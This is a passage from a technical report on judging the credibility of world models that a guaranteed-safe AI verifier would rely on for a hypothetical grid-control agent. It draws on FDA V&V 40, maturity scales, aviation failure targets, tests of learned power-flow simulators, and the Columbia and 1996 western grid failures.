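Someone at the webinar asked FDA whether a device in class III, the highest-risk class, could be approved entirely on computational models if clinical testing was impractical. Donaldson, who leads a review team at FDA, answered that it was possible in theory, but that in practice he would expect it to be "quite challenging" because the model influence would be at its maximum. Model influence is also at its maximum for the grid agent, and a wrong decision would affect more people.

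Medicine also has a fairly close parallel to a world model for a controller. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* applies V&V 40 to simulated patients that engineers use to develop closed-loop critical-care devices, which adjust treatment automatically as the patient's condition changes. The grid's world model would have to do more than help develop a controller, because the verifier would rely on it to approve each of the controller's actions.

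The required rigour also stops rising past a certain severity, however much worse the outcome. Drug A already gets the highest rating for influence, consequence and model risk, because one trial participant could die. A national blackout gets the same ratings, and so would the disasters that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind when they call for guarantees on powerful AI. A team could add levels to its gradations, but the method gives no basis for choosing how many. To choose, the team would have to know how rare the failure needs to be.

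### What to do when credibility falls short

FDA's draft lists five possible responses to a model that is not credible enough for its risk. Users of V&V 40 have much the same choices, because the rigour it requires depends on the context of use and the model's influence, and a team can change either.

The most obvious response is to improve the evidence through more rigorous assessment or more data, which for the grid means more instruments, more recorded faults and better tests of the code. These would all strengthen the guarantee in ordinary conditions, where the model is already strongest.

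Regulators might also accept some of the evidence after deployment. FDA (2026) is taking comments until 19 October on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency thinks exhaustive testing of these devices may be impractical, and is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. That could be sensible for a device whose errors are frequent, small and correctable. Monitoring gives much less protection against an agent whose first serious error may black out the country, unless its errors grow gradually enough to give some warning.

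Alternatively, the team can reduce the model's influence by bringing in other evidence, as the vial manufacturer did with its batch samples. For the grid, this could be a protection system that disconnects some customers when the frequency falls too far, whatever the world model predicts. If the system stopped 99 of every 100 blackouts that model errors would otherwise cause, the tolerable error rate for the model would rise a hundredfold, from about 1 in 175 million half hours to about 1 in 1.75 million. This only works if the protection doesn't fail in the same circumstances as the model. For example, a heatwave that nobody modelled might also disable the protection equipment.

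A human check is another way to reduce the model's influence, and FDA insists on one in drug manufacturing. *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the acting head of FDA's drug centre said an expert from the firm's quality unit must review and authorise any AI recommendation before anyone acts on it. Similarly, a control-room engineer could review the agent's plan for the grid every half hour. But if the engineer judges the plan by running the same world model, the review adds no independent evidence. The engineer may also struggle to stay attentive through thousands of plans that are nearly all fine. Relying more on the engineer to keep the grid safe also means relying less on the proof.

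The draft also allows the sponsor to add controls that mitigate the risk. A cap on how much power the agent can shift at once might limit the damage from its worst plan to a local outage instead of a national one. The specification would then be much easier to meet, but someone would still have to show that the cap is low enough, which also requires a model, though a simpler one. The remaining technical option is to change the modelling approach. For instance, the team could replace its predictions of car owners' behaviour with a set of everything they might do, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest.

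If none of this is enough, the team has to revise or reject the context of use. The regulator could let the agent run only in conditions that the validation data covers, and have human operators take over when a heatwave or a major fault pushes the grid outside them. This suits guaranteed-safe AI fairly well, since its proponents already want world models to include a description of their own limits. But it weakens the guarantee, because a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year that holds only on ordinary days leaves out the days when blackouts are most likely. The operators would also take over when the grid is hardest to run, perhaps out of practice, and the change in conditions would have to be detected early enough for them to do so.

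Rejecting the world model is also a legitimate outcome. The verifier's proof would still be valid, but the regulator would have no good reason to act on it.

### Can grades express a tolerable failure rate?

V&V 40 gives no way to attach a quantitative value to a model's overall credibility, as Craven told the FDA webinar. For example, the top level of a grade for test samples calls for a statistically relevant number. A team could reach that level with enough samples to estimate a typical error, which is far fewer than it would need to show that a disastrous error occurs less than once in 175 million half hours.

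Other parts of the assessment can be quantitative. FDA wants confidence intervals on all performance estimates for AI models, and stricter acceptance criteria when model risk is high. Manufacturers can also compare the model's predictions with a safety threshold when judging whether the evidence is adequate. But the criteria come from case-by-case discussion between the sponsor and the agency. As with the PCMM, the ratings don't assign a failure rate to "high".

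Civil aviation starts by setting a maximum failure rate for each level of severity, which the model risk scale does not do. US and European rules for large passenger aircraft require that any failure condition with catastrophic effects be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. Regulators interpret "extremely improbable" in their guidance as an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The figure is one in ten million for hazardous conditions, the next level down in severity, and one in 100,000 for major ones.

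European guidance explains where the billion came from. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident from operational and airframe-related causes per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these were due to failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally:

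$$\frac{10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per hour for each condition}.$$

In the same units, the grid agent's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is about $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. It covers every way the agent could cause a blackout, so the comparable aviation figure is the total of $10^{-7}$, and the grid limit is about nine times stricter. The grid regulator could also borrow the idea of dividing the allowance. Half might go to the risk that the verifier finds inside the model and half to the risk that the model is wrong. The second half would allow a fatal model error about once in 350 million half hours, which is a usable requirement in the sense that everyone knows what would satisfy it.

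But aviation doesn't use numbers for everything. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a sensor fails from its service record, and combine the rates to see whether the whole system meets the target. Software doesn't wear out, but if its designers overlooked a case, it goes wrong every time that case arises. Manufacturers therefore follow the standard DO-178C, which has five levels based on how bad a failure would be. Each higher level has more demanding development and testing objectives, but manufacturers don't assign it a failure rate.

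A world model that leaves out some way in which a grid can fail is much more like faulty software than a worn pump. Aviation's practice therefore gives some support for accepting graded evidence about a model, even when failure would be catastrophic. But aviation also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, so designers commonly add backup systems that don't share the same fault. The grid agent as described has only one world model, and if an error in that model hid a disaster, the verifier would approve the plan that caused it. A regulator who followed aviation would probably refuse to license that design at any maturity rating, and would first ask for a protection system that works without the model.

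## How would a world model score today?

If the grid regulator asked for maturity profiles now, a conventional physics-based simulation would probably get the best one, with ratings of about 2. A simulator learned from data would get mostly 0s and 1s. A model written by a language model and audited by experts would fall in between, with a 0 for validation. These ratings are rough because they are based on published research about similar models, not on an assessment of a working system. Guaranteed-safe AI also has its own scale for world models, which measures something different from the PCMM.

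### The guaranteed-safe scale

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide "if successfully implemented". This report adds the grid examples in the table.

| Level | World model | What it could mean for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | An agent that imitates past schedules |
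| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts flows and voltages |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular human-made models | A system that proposes many accounts of how faults spread, and gives the textbook account reasonable weight |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited | A simulation program in which engineers have checked every assumption |
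| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Grid equations with a proof that they allow everything the underlying physics allows |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | Out of reach, because in some possible world any plan causes a blackout |

A probabilistic causal model describes what causes what, and with what probability. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a system to mix levels, for instance by using strong models of its engineering and weaker ones of its interactions with people.

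The scale compares approaches before anyone has carried them out, while the PCMM grades evidence a team has already produced. The scale's condition "if successfully implemented" assumes what the PCMM was meant to help assess. Suppose a team proves that its grid equations follow from the laws of physics, but enters the wrong length for a major power line. The approach is still at level 4. To earn high PCMM ratings, the team would have needed an independent check of its inputs and a comparison with measurements, and either could have revealed the mistake.

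Levels 2 to 4 require credence in accepted models, an expert audit and a proof, respectively, but none requires a comparison with measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues name predictive accuracy as a main challenge for models that language models write, but accuracy doesn't determine the level. A black-box simulator could have years of excellent validation and still be at level 1.

They also rate existing approaches a little generously. They put programs written by language models at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them, which seems reasonable. But they put hand-built models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. Their own definition of level 4 requires a formal proof, so a hand-built grid simulation without one belongs no higher than level 3.

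### Illustrative ratings for three candidates

The candidates are a neural network that learned to simulate the grid, a causal model that a language model wrote and experts audited, and a physics-based simulation of the kind engineers already use. To serve as the world model, each would have to cover the whole job, including car owners' habits and the conditions that lead to a blackout. The ratings below are illustrative, and another assessor's could easily differ by a level.

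| Element | Learned simulator | Audited causal model | Physics-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Physics | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Code verification | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Solution verification | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Validation | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *Guaranteed-safe level* | *1* | *3* | *3 at most* |

The audited causal model is two levels above the learned simulator on the guaranteed-safe scale, but one level below it for validation.

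### The learned simulator

A neural network trained on grid data scores 0 for physics because the PCMM assigns level 0 when model forms are "either unknown or fully empirical". Oberkampf and colleagues call a model fully empirical if it rests entirely on statistical fits to data, as this network does.

For electrical models, representation means how faithful the circuit diagram is and how well the team has characterised the components. Most learned grid simulators take the layout of the network as an input, which justifies a 1, but some leave out important details. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested three publicly released models, GENCO, LUMINA and GridSFM. LUMINA's inputs don't include the resistance, reactance or rating of each line, so lengthening 12 lines in a test grid with 118 buses (nodes where lines meet) changed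 the correct answers but not LUMINA's. On the original grid, LUMINA was five times as accurate as the DC approximation, a simplified linear version of the power-flow equations. With the lines six times as long, its error was 1.8 times that of the approximation.

Ordinary software testing and comparisons with a conventional solver earn a 1 for code verification. Level 2 requires some convergence tests, which don't apply to a network that produces its answer in a single pass because it has no calculation to refine.

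For solution verification, the nearest equivalent to numerical error is how badly an answer violates the equations, for example by having more power arrive at a bus than leaves it. *GENCO* (2026), the paper on one of the three models, reports very large worst-case violations for every neural solver it compares, often exceeding several times the average apparent power, a standard measure of electrical load. This puts the simulator at level 0. Uncertainty also scores 0 because these models return one answer with no estimate of its error.

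The 1 for validation assumes that the operator compares the network's predictions with its archive of ordinary half hours. Most published tests would score lower because they use no measurements from a real grid. *Can Time Series Foundation Models Serve as Surrogates for Power Systems* (2026) reports on a learned simulator of what happens in the seconds after a disturbance. The test set had 178 disturbances on a nine-bus grid, but these and the other 1,622 samples all came from a conventional simulator. Jolotia and Pareek also treated a solver's results as the truth. Such tests are still useful for showing whether a network reproduces the equations.

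The tests do show how these models behave near a collapse. As demand rises, voltages fall more and more steeply until the grid reaches a limit beyond which the power-flow equations have no solution. The training data went up to only about 1.25 times normal load. Jolotia and Pareek raised the load to the limit, which for GENCO's test cases was between 2.45 and 3.43 times normal. Even after extra training on the test grid, GENCO predicted a much gentler fall in voltage than the true one, and its errors at the limit were two to three orders of magnitude larger than in its training range. On a 2,000-bus grid, LUMINA was 2.5 times as accurate as the DC approximation at normal load but 16 times worse at the limit.

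GridSFM did much better. It stayed more accurate than the approximation all the way to the limit, probably in part because its training included higher loads than LUMINA's. But it kept giving answers beyond the limit, where no correct answer exists. A conventional solver would have failed to converge there, which would have alerted the operator.

### The audited causal model

The second candidate is a readable program, so engineers can check its assumptions. How much they would have to correct depends on how well language models write such programs. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They described nine simple games with known rules and asked each language model three times per game for a formal model with players, states, actions and transition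 probabilities.

This produced 135 models, and 134 passed a mechanical audit, which checked, for instance, that probabilities added up to one and that each model's parts were consistent. When the researchers compared each model with a reference they had written themselves, ignoring differences in names and order, only 28 matched exactly.

They also scored partial agreement. Coverage, $C$, is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces. Precision, $P$, is the share of the generated structure that the reference supports. The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

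$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P+C}.$$

The valid models had a mean score of 0.366 and a median of 0.178. For comparison, a model that contained the entire reference plus three times as much invented structure would score 0.4, with a coverage of 1 and a precision of 0.25.

In the games, the language models mostly erred by adding structure. Claude Opus 5 passed the mechanical audit every time but had the lowest mean F1, 0.171. In one game it introduced bids that the description ruled out, and its model of the game grew to 101 states. In open-ended situations, four of the five language models tended to omit expected structure instead, with coverage between 0.21 and 0.38. Omissions are more dangerous for a guarantee, because a verifier cannot find a blackout that the world model cannot produce.

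Other checks missed most of this. An automated checklist of required and forbidden elements passed all 135 game models. Repeating a request often produced a different game model, and only 4 of the 45 pairings of language model and game matched the reference in all three runs. Changing only the place named in one scenario led Llama 3.3 to write a model with 16 states instead of 8. If the verifier's result depends on which draft the engineers receive, their audit has to be good enough to remove the differences between drafts.

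The scores probably overstate the problem somewhat. A game can reasonably be formalised in several ways, and the comparison penalises legitimate choices about the level of detail. The researchers also switched off the language models' reasoning for the games. Nobody corrected the output, whereas the grid candidate gets a full expert audit. But a national grid is far larger than any of these games, and auditors have no reference to compare the candidate with. The study didn't test whether experts would find the errors.

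The ratings of 1 are for a program with sensible tests, a simplified account of the main components, some physical equations and explicit probabilities. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) argues that a language model can propose such a model, but accepting it takes physical and numerical tests. It adds that putting physics into the prompt does not make the result valid.

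Validation gets a 0 because the PCMM's level 0 covers accuracy assessments "based almost entirely on judgment and experience", and an expert audit consists largely of both. The audit therefore adds nothing to this candidate's validation rating, although it raises the candidate to level 3 on the guaranteed-safe scale. The team could reach level 1 fairly quickly by running the program on past half hours and comparing the results with the records.

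### The physics-based model

Conventional simulation is the strongest candidate because engineers know the equations for generators and lines and can solve them with mature software. *Predicting Power-System Dynamic Trajectories with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a learned alternative but still calls conventional simulation the gold standard when accurate models and parameters are available. It adds that the parameters are often uncertain or change over time, for example when a manufacturer updates a controller. Conventional simulation therefore scores a 1 for uncertainty if the team varies the parameters but has to make strong assumptions about how far off they could be.

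A score of 2 for representation means the team has defined the major components well, along with some minor ones. New kinds of load make this harder. *Comparison of Open-Source PSCAD EMT Models for Large-Scale AI Data Centers* (2026) gives four detailed electrical models of data centres between 13 and 21 points out of 41 for the features they include. The models represent the computing load and backup power supplies well, but leave out the protection relays inside the site and the feedback from cooling. A grid model that relied on them could be wrong about whether a large data centre stays connected during a disturbance, which matters when the frequency is already falling.

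The physics rating is 1.5 because the parts of the model that cover equipment and people would score differently. Level 2 requires physics-based models of all important processes. The equations for equipment could meet that requirement, but the part that covers car owners' habits has to be a statistical fit. If assessors rated car owners as a separate subsystem, as the PCMM allows, that subsystem would score 0 for physics, the same as the neural network.

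Testers can run a power-flow program on small networks and independently check its answers against Kirchhoff's current law, which requires the currents into and out of each bus to balance. *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (2026) compares solvers on 15 grids and keeps the cases in which a solver fails to converge. Such work supports a score of 2 for both kinds of verification. Level 3 would be harder to reach for solution verification, because solvers have the most trouble when the grid is close to collapse.

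A validation score of 2 depends on having tests of individual power stations and recordings of a few large failures. Level 3 requires whole-system tests "very similar to the application", which for this agent would include tests on a grid near collapse with the agent in control.

### Can a learned model capture the underlying dynamics?

The learned simulator's 0 for physics may seem harsh, since a network might learn the right laws without anyone writing them down. Researchers have tested whether networks do this, mostly on simple mechanics.

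Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should be easy for anything that had learned Newton's laws, but its force predictions were poor. They searched for a formula that fitted these predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and one contained a single mass and no distance. For a comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, the search found the correct law every time.

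If the orbits had been real, this transformer's position predictions would have earned an excellent rating on the PCMM's validation row. Users would have learned only from its physics rating that they shouldn't rely on it for anything else.

More recent evidence is kinder to learned models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six video generators to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. They used 5,206 simulated videos, and no part of the training objective mentioned physics. A real pendulum swings more slowly the wider it swings, with a period of roughly

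$$T(\theta_0) \approx T_n\left(1+\frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right),$$

where $T_n$ is the period of a small swing and $\theta_0$ is the widest angle in radians. The effect is small, about 7% between 10° and 60°, and accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training data. Five of the six models still reproduced it if they first saw two seconds of correct motion. The best one, Wan, also got the timing about right for lamps longer and shorter than any in its training.

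The same models failed in ways that matter for safety. Given a single starting image of a lamp held at 60°, two of them left it hanging in mid-air in all 40 trials. In another test, a version of Wan trained on several systems predicted the motion of a block rocking on a floor. The block's rotation should have slowed abruptly at each impact, but in the model it slowed by only 31% of the correct amount. Li and colleagues suggest that sustained motion is easier to learn than brief impacts. If the same holds for power grids, a learned simulator could predict daily cycles well but do poorly on the half second after a large generator fails.

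Without special training, video generators do worse. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, had eight of them produce 1,280 videos of 40 simple experiments and tested whether the results obeyed the relevant law. A ball thrown at 45°, for example, should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels. The best model scored 57.76 out of 100. Two of the eight, Wan and HunyuanVideo, were also among the six that Li and colleagues adapted, none of which could produce a normal swing beforehand.

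For the grid, the pendulum experiment is the closer parallel, because the verifier needs the same outputs in new conditions, not a new kind of output. The experiment shows that a fully empirical model can sometimes extrapolate correctly. This earns no credit in the PCMM's physics row, which concerns the form of the model. Li and colleagues, by contrast, count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the network. Their evidence would count under validation instead, if someone repeated the comparison with real measurements.

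### Which ratings more work could raise

The learned simulator's representation rating is probably the easiest to improve, because developers can give the network more information about the grid. GridSFM takes line parameters as inputs, and it predicted generator output at least as accurately as the DC approximation at every line length Jolotia and Pareek tried. But when the lines on the 2,000-bus grid were eight times as long, a conventional solver that started from GridSFM's settings found a solution in only 70% of cases.

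The team could also raise the uncertainty rating. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training networks to represent a distribution over possible theories, so that disagreement between theories shows where the model is unsure. They concede that calculating this exactly is usually infeasible, and rely on approximations that improve with more computing. This approach could justify a 1 and perhaps a 2. The recordings that would earn the physics-based model a 2 for validation could earn this model a 2 as well, but it would go no higher, for the same reason.

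Solution verification is harder. The team could check the power balance of every answer and reject the bad ones, which might earn a 1. But in Jolotia and Pareek's tests on the 118-bus grid, LUMINA's imbalance stayed at 136 megawatts as the lines got longer, while its actual error grew. More training data helps only up to a point. GENCO's errors on the original grid kept falling as the number of solved training cases rose to 250,000, but on a grid with an added line they stopped falling at about 10,000 cases and remained more than ten times as large as on the original.

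No amount of data or testing would raise the physics rating of a purely statistical model, so developers would have to change the model itself. In the PCMM, a semi-empirical model, which conserves mass, momentum and energy but relies on calibration for important parameters, can earn a 1. The simulator tested on the nine-bus grid was trained with a penalty for physically inconsistent forecasts, but that probably isn't enough for a 1, since a penalty discourages violations without ruling them out.

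Developers could instead use the network's output as the starting point for a conventional solver, which either converges on a solution or reports that it has failed. This removes the silent errors and may still save time. But the solver's equations would then be the world model, and the regulator would have to rate them like any other physics-based model.

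## How far does validation evidence reach beyond the tested conditions?

None of the three candidate world models could earn a 3 for validation, because nobody has tested a national grid near collapse with the agent in control. To use any of them, the regulator would have to trust its predictions for untested conditions. Engineers often extrapolate successfully, mostly when they understand the physics and no new effects appear. But extrapolation went badly before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and the standard models of the western North American grid failed to reproduce its break-up in 1996. Rare errors are a problem even without extrapolation. It would take about 30,000 years of flawless operation to show that the world model's errors are as rare as the grid agent's limit requires.

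### Interpolation, extrapolation and levels of testing

A model interpolates when it predicts for conditions between tested ones and extrapolates when it predicts for conditions outside them. If grid operators have recordings from the loss of a 500-megawatt generator and a 1,500-megawatt one, predicting the effect of losing 1,000 megawatts is interpolation and predicting the effect of losing 3,000 is extrapolation. Interpolation is usually safer, but relays disconnect equipment when voltage or frequency crosses a set value, so a grid's behaviour can change abruptly between two recorded sizes of loss.

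It is also easy to extrapolate without noticing. A grid's state depends on many conditions, such as demand, wind, sunshine, temperature, and which lines are out for repair. If there are 20 such conditions and the recordings span 90% of the range of each, they span at most $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of the possible combinations. An engineer who checks the conditions one at a time will find nearly every half hour inside the tested range, even though most combinations are outside it.

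Oberkampf and colleagues list several sources of uncertainty in a prediction, including random variation in the model's parameters, the limits of the validation data, and the interpolation or extrapolation itself. Another is uncertainty about the scenario, such as whether the system is already damaged. This matters for the grid because large blackouts often start when some equipment is already out of service.

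Oberkampf and colleagues arrange validation tests in a hierarchy, with integral effects tests of the complete system at the top and separate effects tests of its parts lower down. The lower-level tests can cover conditions that tests of the complete system cannot. For example, a laboratory can repeatedly subject a battery to the voltages of a blackout, but operators will never do that to a country's grid. In the laboratory, however, the battery has no effect on the voltage it receives. On the grid, its response changes the voltage, which changes what other equipment does, which in turn affects the battery. Oberkampf and colleagues call this two-way coupling. A team could therefore have an excellent model of each component but a poor model of the grid.

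### What can justify an extrapolation

The best justification for extending validation evidence beyond the tested conditions is physics that engineers have good reason to think stays the same. Kirchhoff's laws, for example, hold during a blackout as well as in normal operation. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on this at level 4 of their scale, where a proof ties the world model to the laws of physics. The specification would also require the AI system never to move the world into conditions where those laws are in doubt. They expect the main obstacle to be the enormous amount of computation required.

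They also give bridges as a historical example of what theory can do. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade, so engineers could build new kinds of bridges without waiting to see which ones collapsed. But 0.4% per decade is about 4 in 10,000 per year, four times the grid agent's limit. Even though bridges are among the best-understood structures, this bound on their average failure rate would not meet the agent's specification.

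Physics also covers only part of a grid model. It determines the current in a line, but not the voltage at which a manufacturer programs a solar farm to disconnect or when people plug in their cars. Models of these behaviors are fitted to data, and Oberkampf and colleagues say that a fully empirical model should not be used beyond the range of its calibration. A simulation can therefore include some parts that extrapolate well and others that should not be extrapolated.

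Tests of separate components can justify extrapolating to untested conditions if the team also understands how the components interact. The argument is strongest when the new conditions keep each component within the range tested in the laboratory and create no new interactions. A blackout tends to create new interactions, because one power station's disconnection causes the next.

A team can also estimate the model's error and extend that estimate beyond the tested conditions. Oberkampf and colleagues recommend a function that describes the mismatch between predictions and measurements across the validation domain. Suppose a grid model underestimates the dip in frequency by 2% when 500 megawatts are lost, by 4% at 1,000 and by 6% at 1,500. A straight line through these errors gives 12% at 3,000 megawatts, and the team could widen its predictions accordingly. This is better than ignoring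 the error, but it is still an extrapolation, and there is usually less theory behind the trend in a model's errors than behind the model.

### A score that takes coverage into account

Hemez, Atamturktur and Unal (2010), in *Defining Predictive Maturity for Validated Numerical Simulations*, tried to put some of this into a number. They argued that a good fit to the available measurements is not enough to make a model mature. It also matters how many adjustable parameters, or "knobs", the modellers used to obtain the fit, and how much of the application domain the experiments cover. Their Predictive Maturity Index is

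$$\mathrm{PMI} = \eta_C \left(\frac{N_R}{N_K}\right)^{\gamma_1} (1-\delta_S)^{\gamma_2}\, e^{-(1-\eta_C^2)^{\gamma_3}}.$$

Here $\eta_C$ is the coverage, from 0 to 1, $N_K$ is the number of knobs, $N_R$ is a reference number of knobs, and $\delta_S$ is the mismatch with the measurements, scaled between 0 and 1. The three exponents $\gamma$ set the weights of coverage, number of knobs and mismatch. The index reaches 1 only if coverage is complete, the fit is perfect and the model has no more knobs than the reference.

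Coverage appears twice in the index, so the score falls steeply as coverage drops. With every exponent set to 1 and the reference number of knobs, a model that fits its measurements perfectly scores 0.48 at 75% coverage, 0.24 at 50% and about 0.10 at 25%. A model with full coverage but a scaled mismatch of 0.75 scores 0.25, slightly more than the perfectly fitting model at 50% coverage. At the 12% coverage in the example of 20 conditions, a perfect fit scores less than 0.05.

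Adding tunable parameters also lowers the index. If a team doubles the number of parameters and so reduces the mismatch from 0.3 to 0.1, the index still falls by about a third, because the better fit does not make up for the extra freedom to tune.

The researchers tested the index on a model of the strength of beryllium, recalculating it as they added experiments. Coverage mattered as much as fit, and the index levelled off once there were enough experiments. A team can therefore use the index to help decide whether another experiment is worth the money. It is better than the PCMM for this purpose because the PCMM has no formula for coverage.

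The grid regulator would get less from it. A natural measure of coverage is the share of the application domain's volume inside the region spanned by the experiments, which weights all parts of the domain equally. If the recordings covered 99% of the domain and every blackout began in the other 1%, a perfect fit would still score 0.97. A volume measure also ignores gaps between the experiments. The index is not a probability either, so a model that scores 0.97 might err once in a thousand half hours or once in a billion.

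### Crater and the loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 81.9 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank struck its left wing. Engineers had to judge the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later described how they did it.

Analysts at Boeing used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deep debris will penetrate the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. It goes back to a 1966 equation for the impact of tiny meteoroids. Leaving out the properties of the tile, the predicted depth $p$ follows

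$$p \propto \left(\frac{L}{d}\right)^{0.45} d\,\rho^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3},$$

where $L$, $d$ and $\rho$ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. $V$ is the part of its velocity perpendicular to the tile, and $V^*$ is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating.

The tests behind Crater used projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. Nobody had tested larger ones because nobody believed debris that size could hit the shuttle. The foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the size of the largest test projectile. One of the analysts' initial estimates put it at 640 times.

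The foam's density, speed and ratio of length to diameter were all within the formula's limits, but its diameter was 6 inches and the limit was 2. At a fixed shape and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter, so the calculation assumed that this trend continued to three times the size at which it was known to hold. Counting how many inputs were in range would not have shown a reviewer the size of this extrapolation, because most of them were.

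Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. But it had overpredicted damage in the tests with small projectiles, so engineers regarded it as conservative. They also knew that the formula ignores the denser layer at the bottom of each tile, and they concluded that the foam had not gone through. They had extrapolated the direction of the model's error as well as its prediction, and the tests gave them no basis for assuming that Crater would still overpredict damage at 400 times the volume. The board wrote that Crater's precision outside its validated limits is unknown.

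The foam had actually hit the wing's leading edge, which is made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. For this material the analysts had a similar formula, calibrated in 1984 with cylinders of ice 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, or about 2.3 cubic inches. Under this formula, debris would penetrate if it struck at more than 15 degrees. In the one scenario where the foam hit the leading edge, it struck at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it would not penetrate even at that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the leading edge further.

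Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. That July, investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a leading-edge panel at 777 feet per second. The foam made a hole 16 inches square. Warwick reported at the time that the damage surprised the testers.

A maturity profile would probably have helped here, because a pure extrapolation earns only a 1 on the relevant sub-elements of the 2013 version of the PCMM, and managers would have seen that score. The board found that nobody had fully presented the assumptions and uncertainty to managers. The engineer who ran Crater had formal training and a certificate from Boeing, but he had used the program only twice before and had reservations about applying it to the foam. His certificate showed that he could run the program, not that the program could handle debris of that size.

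Columbia also flew with bolt catchers that NASA had certified by extrapolation. These parts trap pieces of the bolts that hold the booster rockets. According to Spaceflight Now's list of the board's findings, NASA based the certification on analysis of similar but not identical catchers and tested none of the flight hardware. The few catchers that the board had tested lacked the required margin of safety. The hardware had changed after the earlier tests, and this kind of extrapolation is easy to overlook.

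### The grid failures of 1996 and 2025

On 10 August 1996 the western North American grid broke into four parts, cutting off 30,390 megawatts of demand and 7.49 million customers. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt tried to reproduce the event with the standard models in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999). They started from accurate data on the power flows just before the final minutes, but the simulated grid stayed stable.

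The real grid was weak from the start. Two 500-kilovolt lines were already out of service, and a transformer that supported the voltage was down for maintenance. At 15:42:37 a third large line, carrying 1,300 megawatts, sagged towards a tree and short-circuited. Its load moved to other lines, and two of those failed about five minutes later. Then faulty protection equipment began shutting down thirteen generators at the McNary dam, one after another. Power began to swing back and forth across the region roughly every four seconds. The swings stayed about the same size at first, then grew. At 15:48:52, 75 seconds after the first McNary generator stopped, the main link to California disconnected.

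In the simulation, the swings died away and voltages did not decline as they had in reality. After McNary, frequency dipped only 60% as far as recorded. The large direct-current line to California carried constant power in the simulation, but power on the real line had swung too, which made the swings worse.

Kosterev and colleagues then made five changes to the model, including adding the detailed controls of the direct-current line and of several hydroelectric plants. They stopped large steam plants from responding quickly to the falling frequency, since many such plants don't, and the simulated dip then matched the recording closely. They also added the automatic system that raises power stations' output after a loss, which engineers usually leave out of simulations this short. In 1996 that system had raised output at dams whose power had to cross lines already under strain, which made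 the disturbance worse. Any world model for the grid agent would need to represent such effects accurately.

After these four changes, the simulated swings still died away faster than the real ones. The researchers then replaced the standard model of customer demand with one that included more electric motors, because air conditioners and irrigation pumps were running that Saturday. With this change, the simulation matched the real swings very well. Just before the break-up, the real swings had a damping of −7.62%, meaning each was about 60% larger than the one before. The revised model gave −6.35%, or growth of about 50% per swing.

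This was an achievement, but the researchers had fitted the model to the event it reproduced. Most of their changes had independent support because they described equipment known to exist. The change to demand had less, since they made it to improve the match. In a later presentation, Kosterev (2013) wrote that engineers can adjust a model of demand to reproduce past events accurately, but that it can predict the future response "only in principle, and not in detail".

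The remedy was more validation of components. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports that the body responsible for the western grid began to require performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years. Engineers feed the results into their models, and NASPI, a North American group that promotes precise grid measurements, points out that they need to keep doing so because power plants and grids change. Validation evidence therefore goes out of date, as well as covering a limited range of conditions.

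The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a less clear case. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, summarises the March 2026 final report of the association's expert panel. The panel blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators. The summary doesn't list inaccurate models among them, so it isn't evidence of a modelling failure like the one in 1996.

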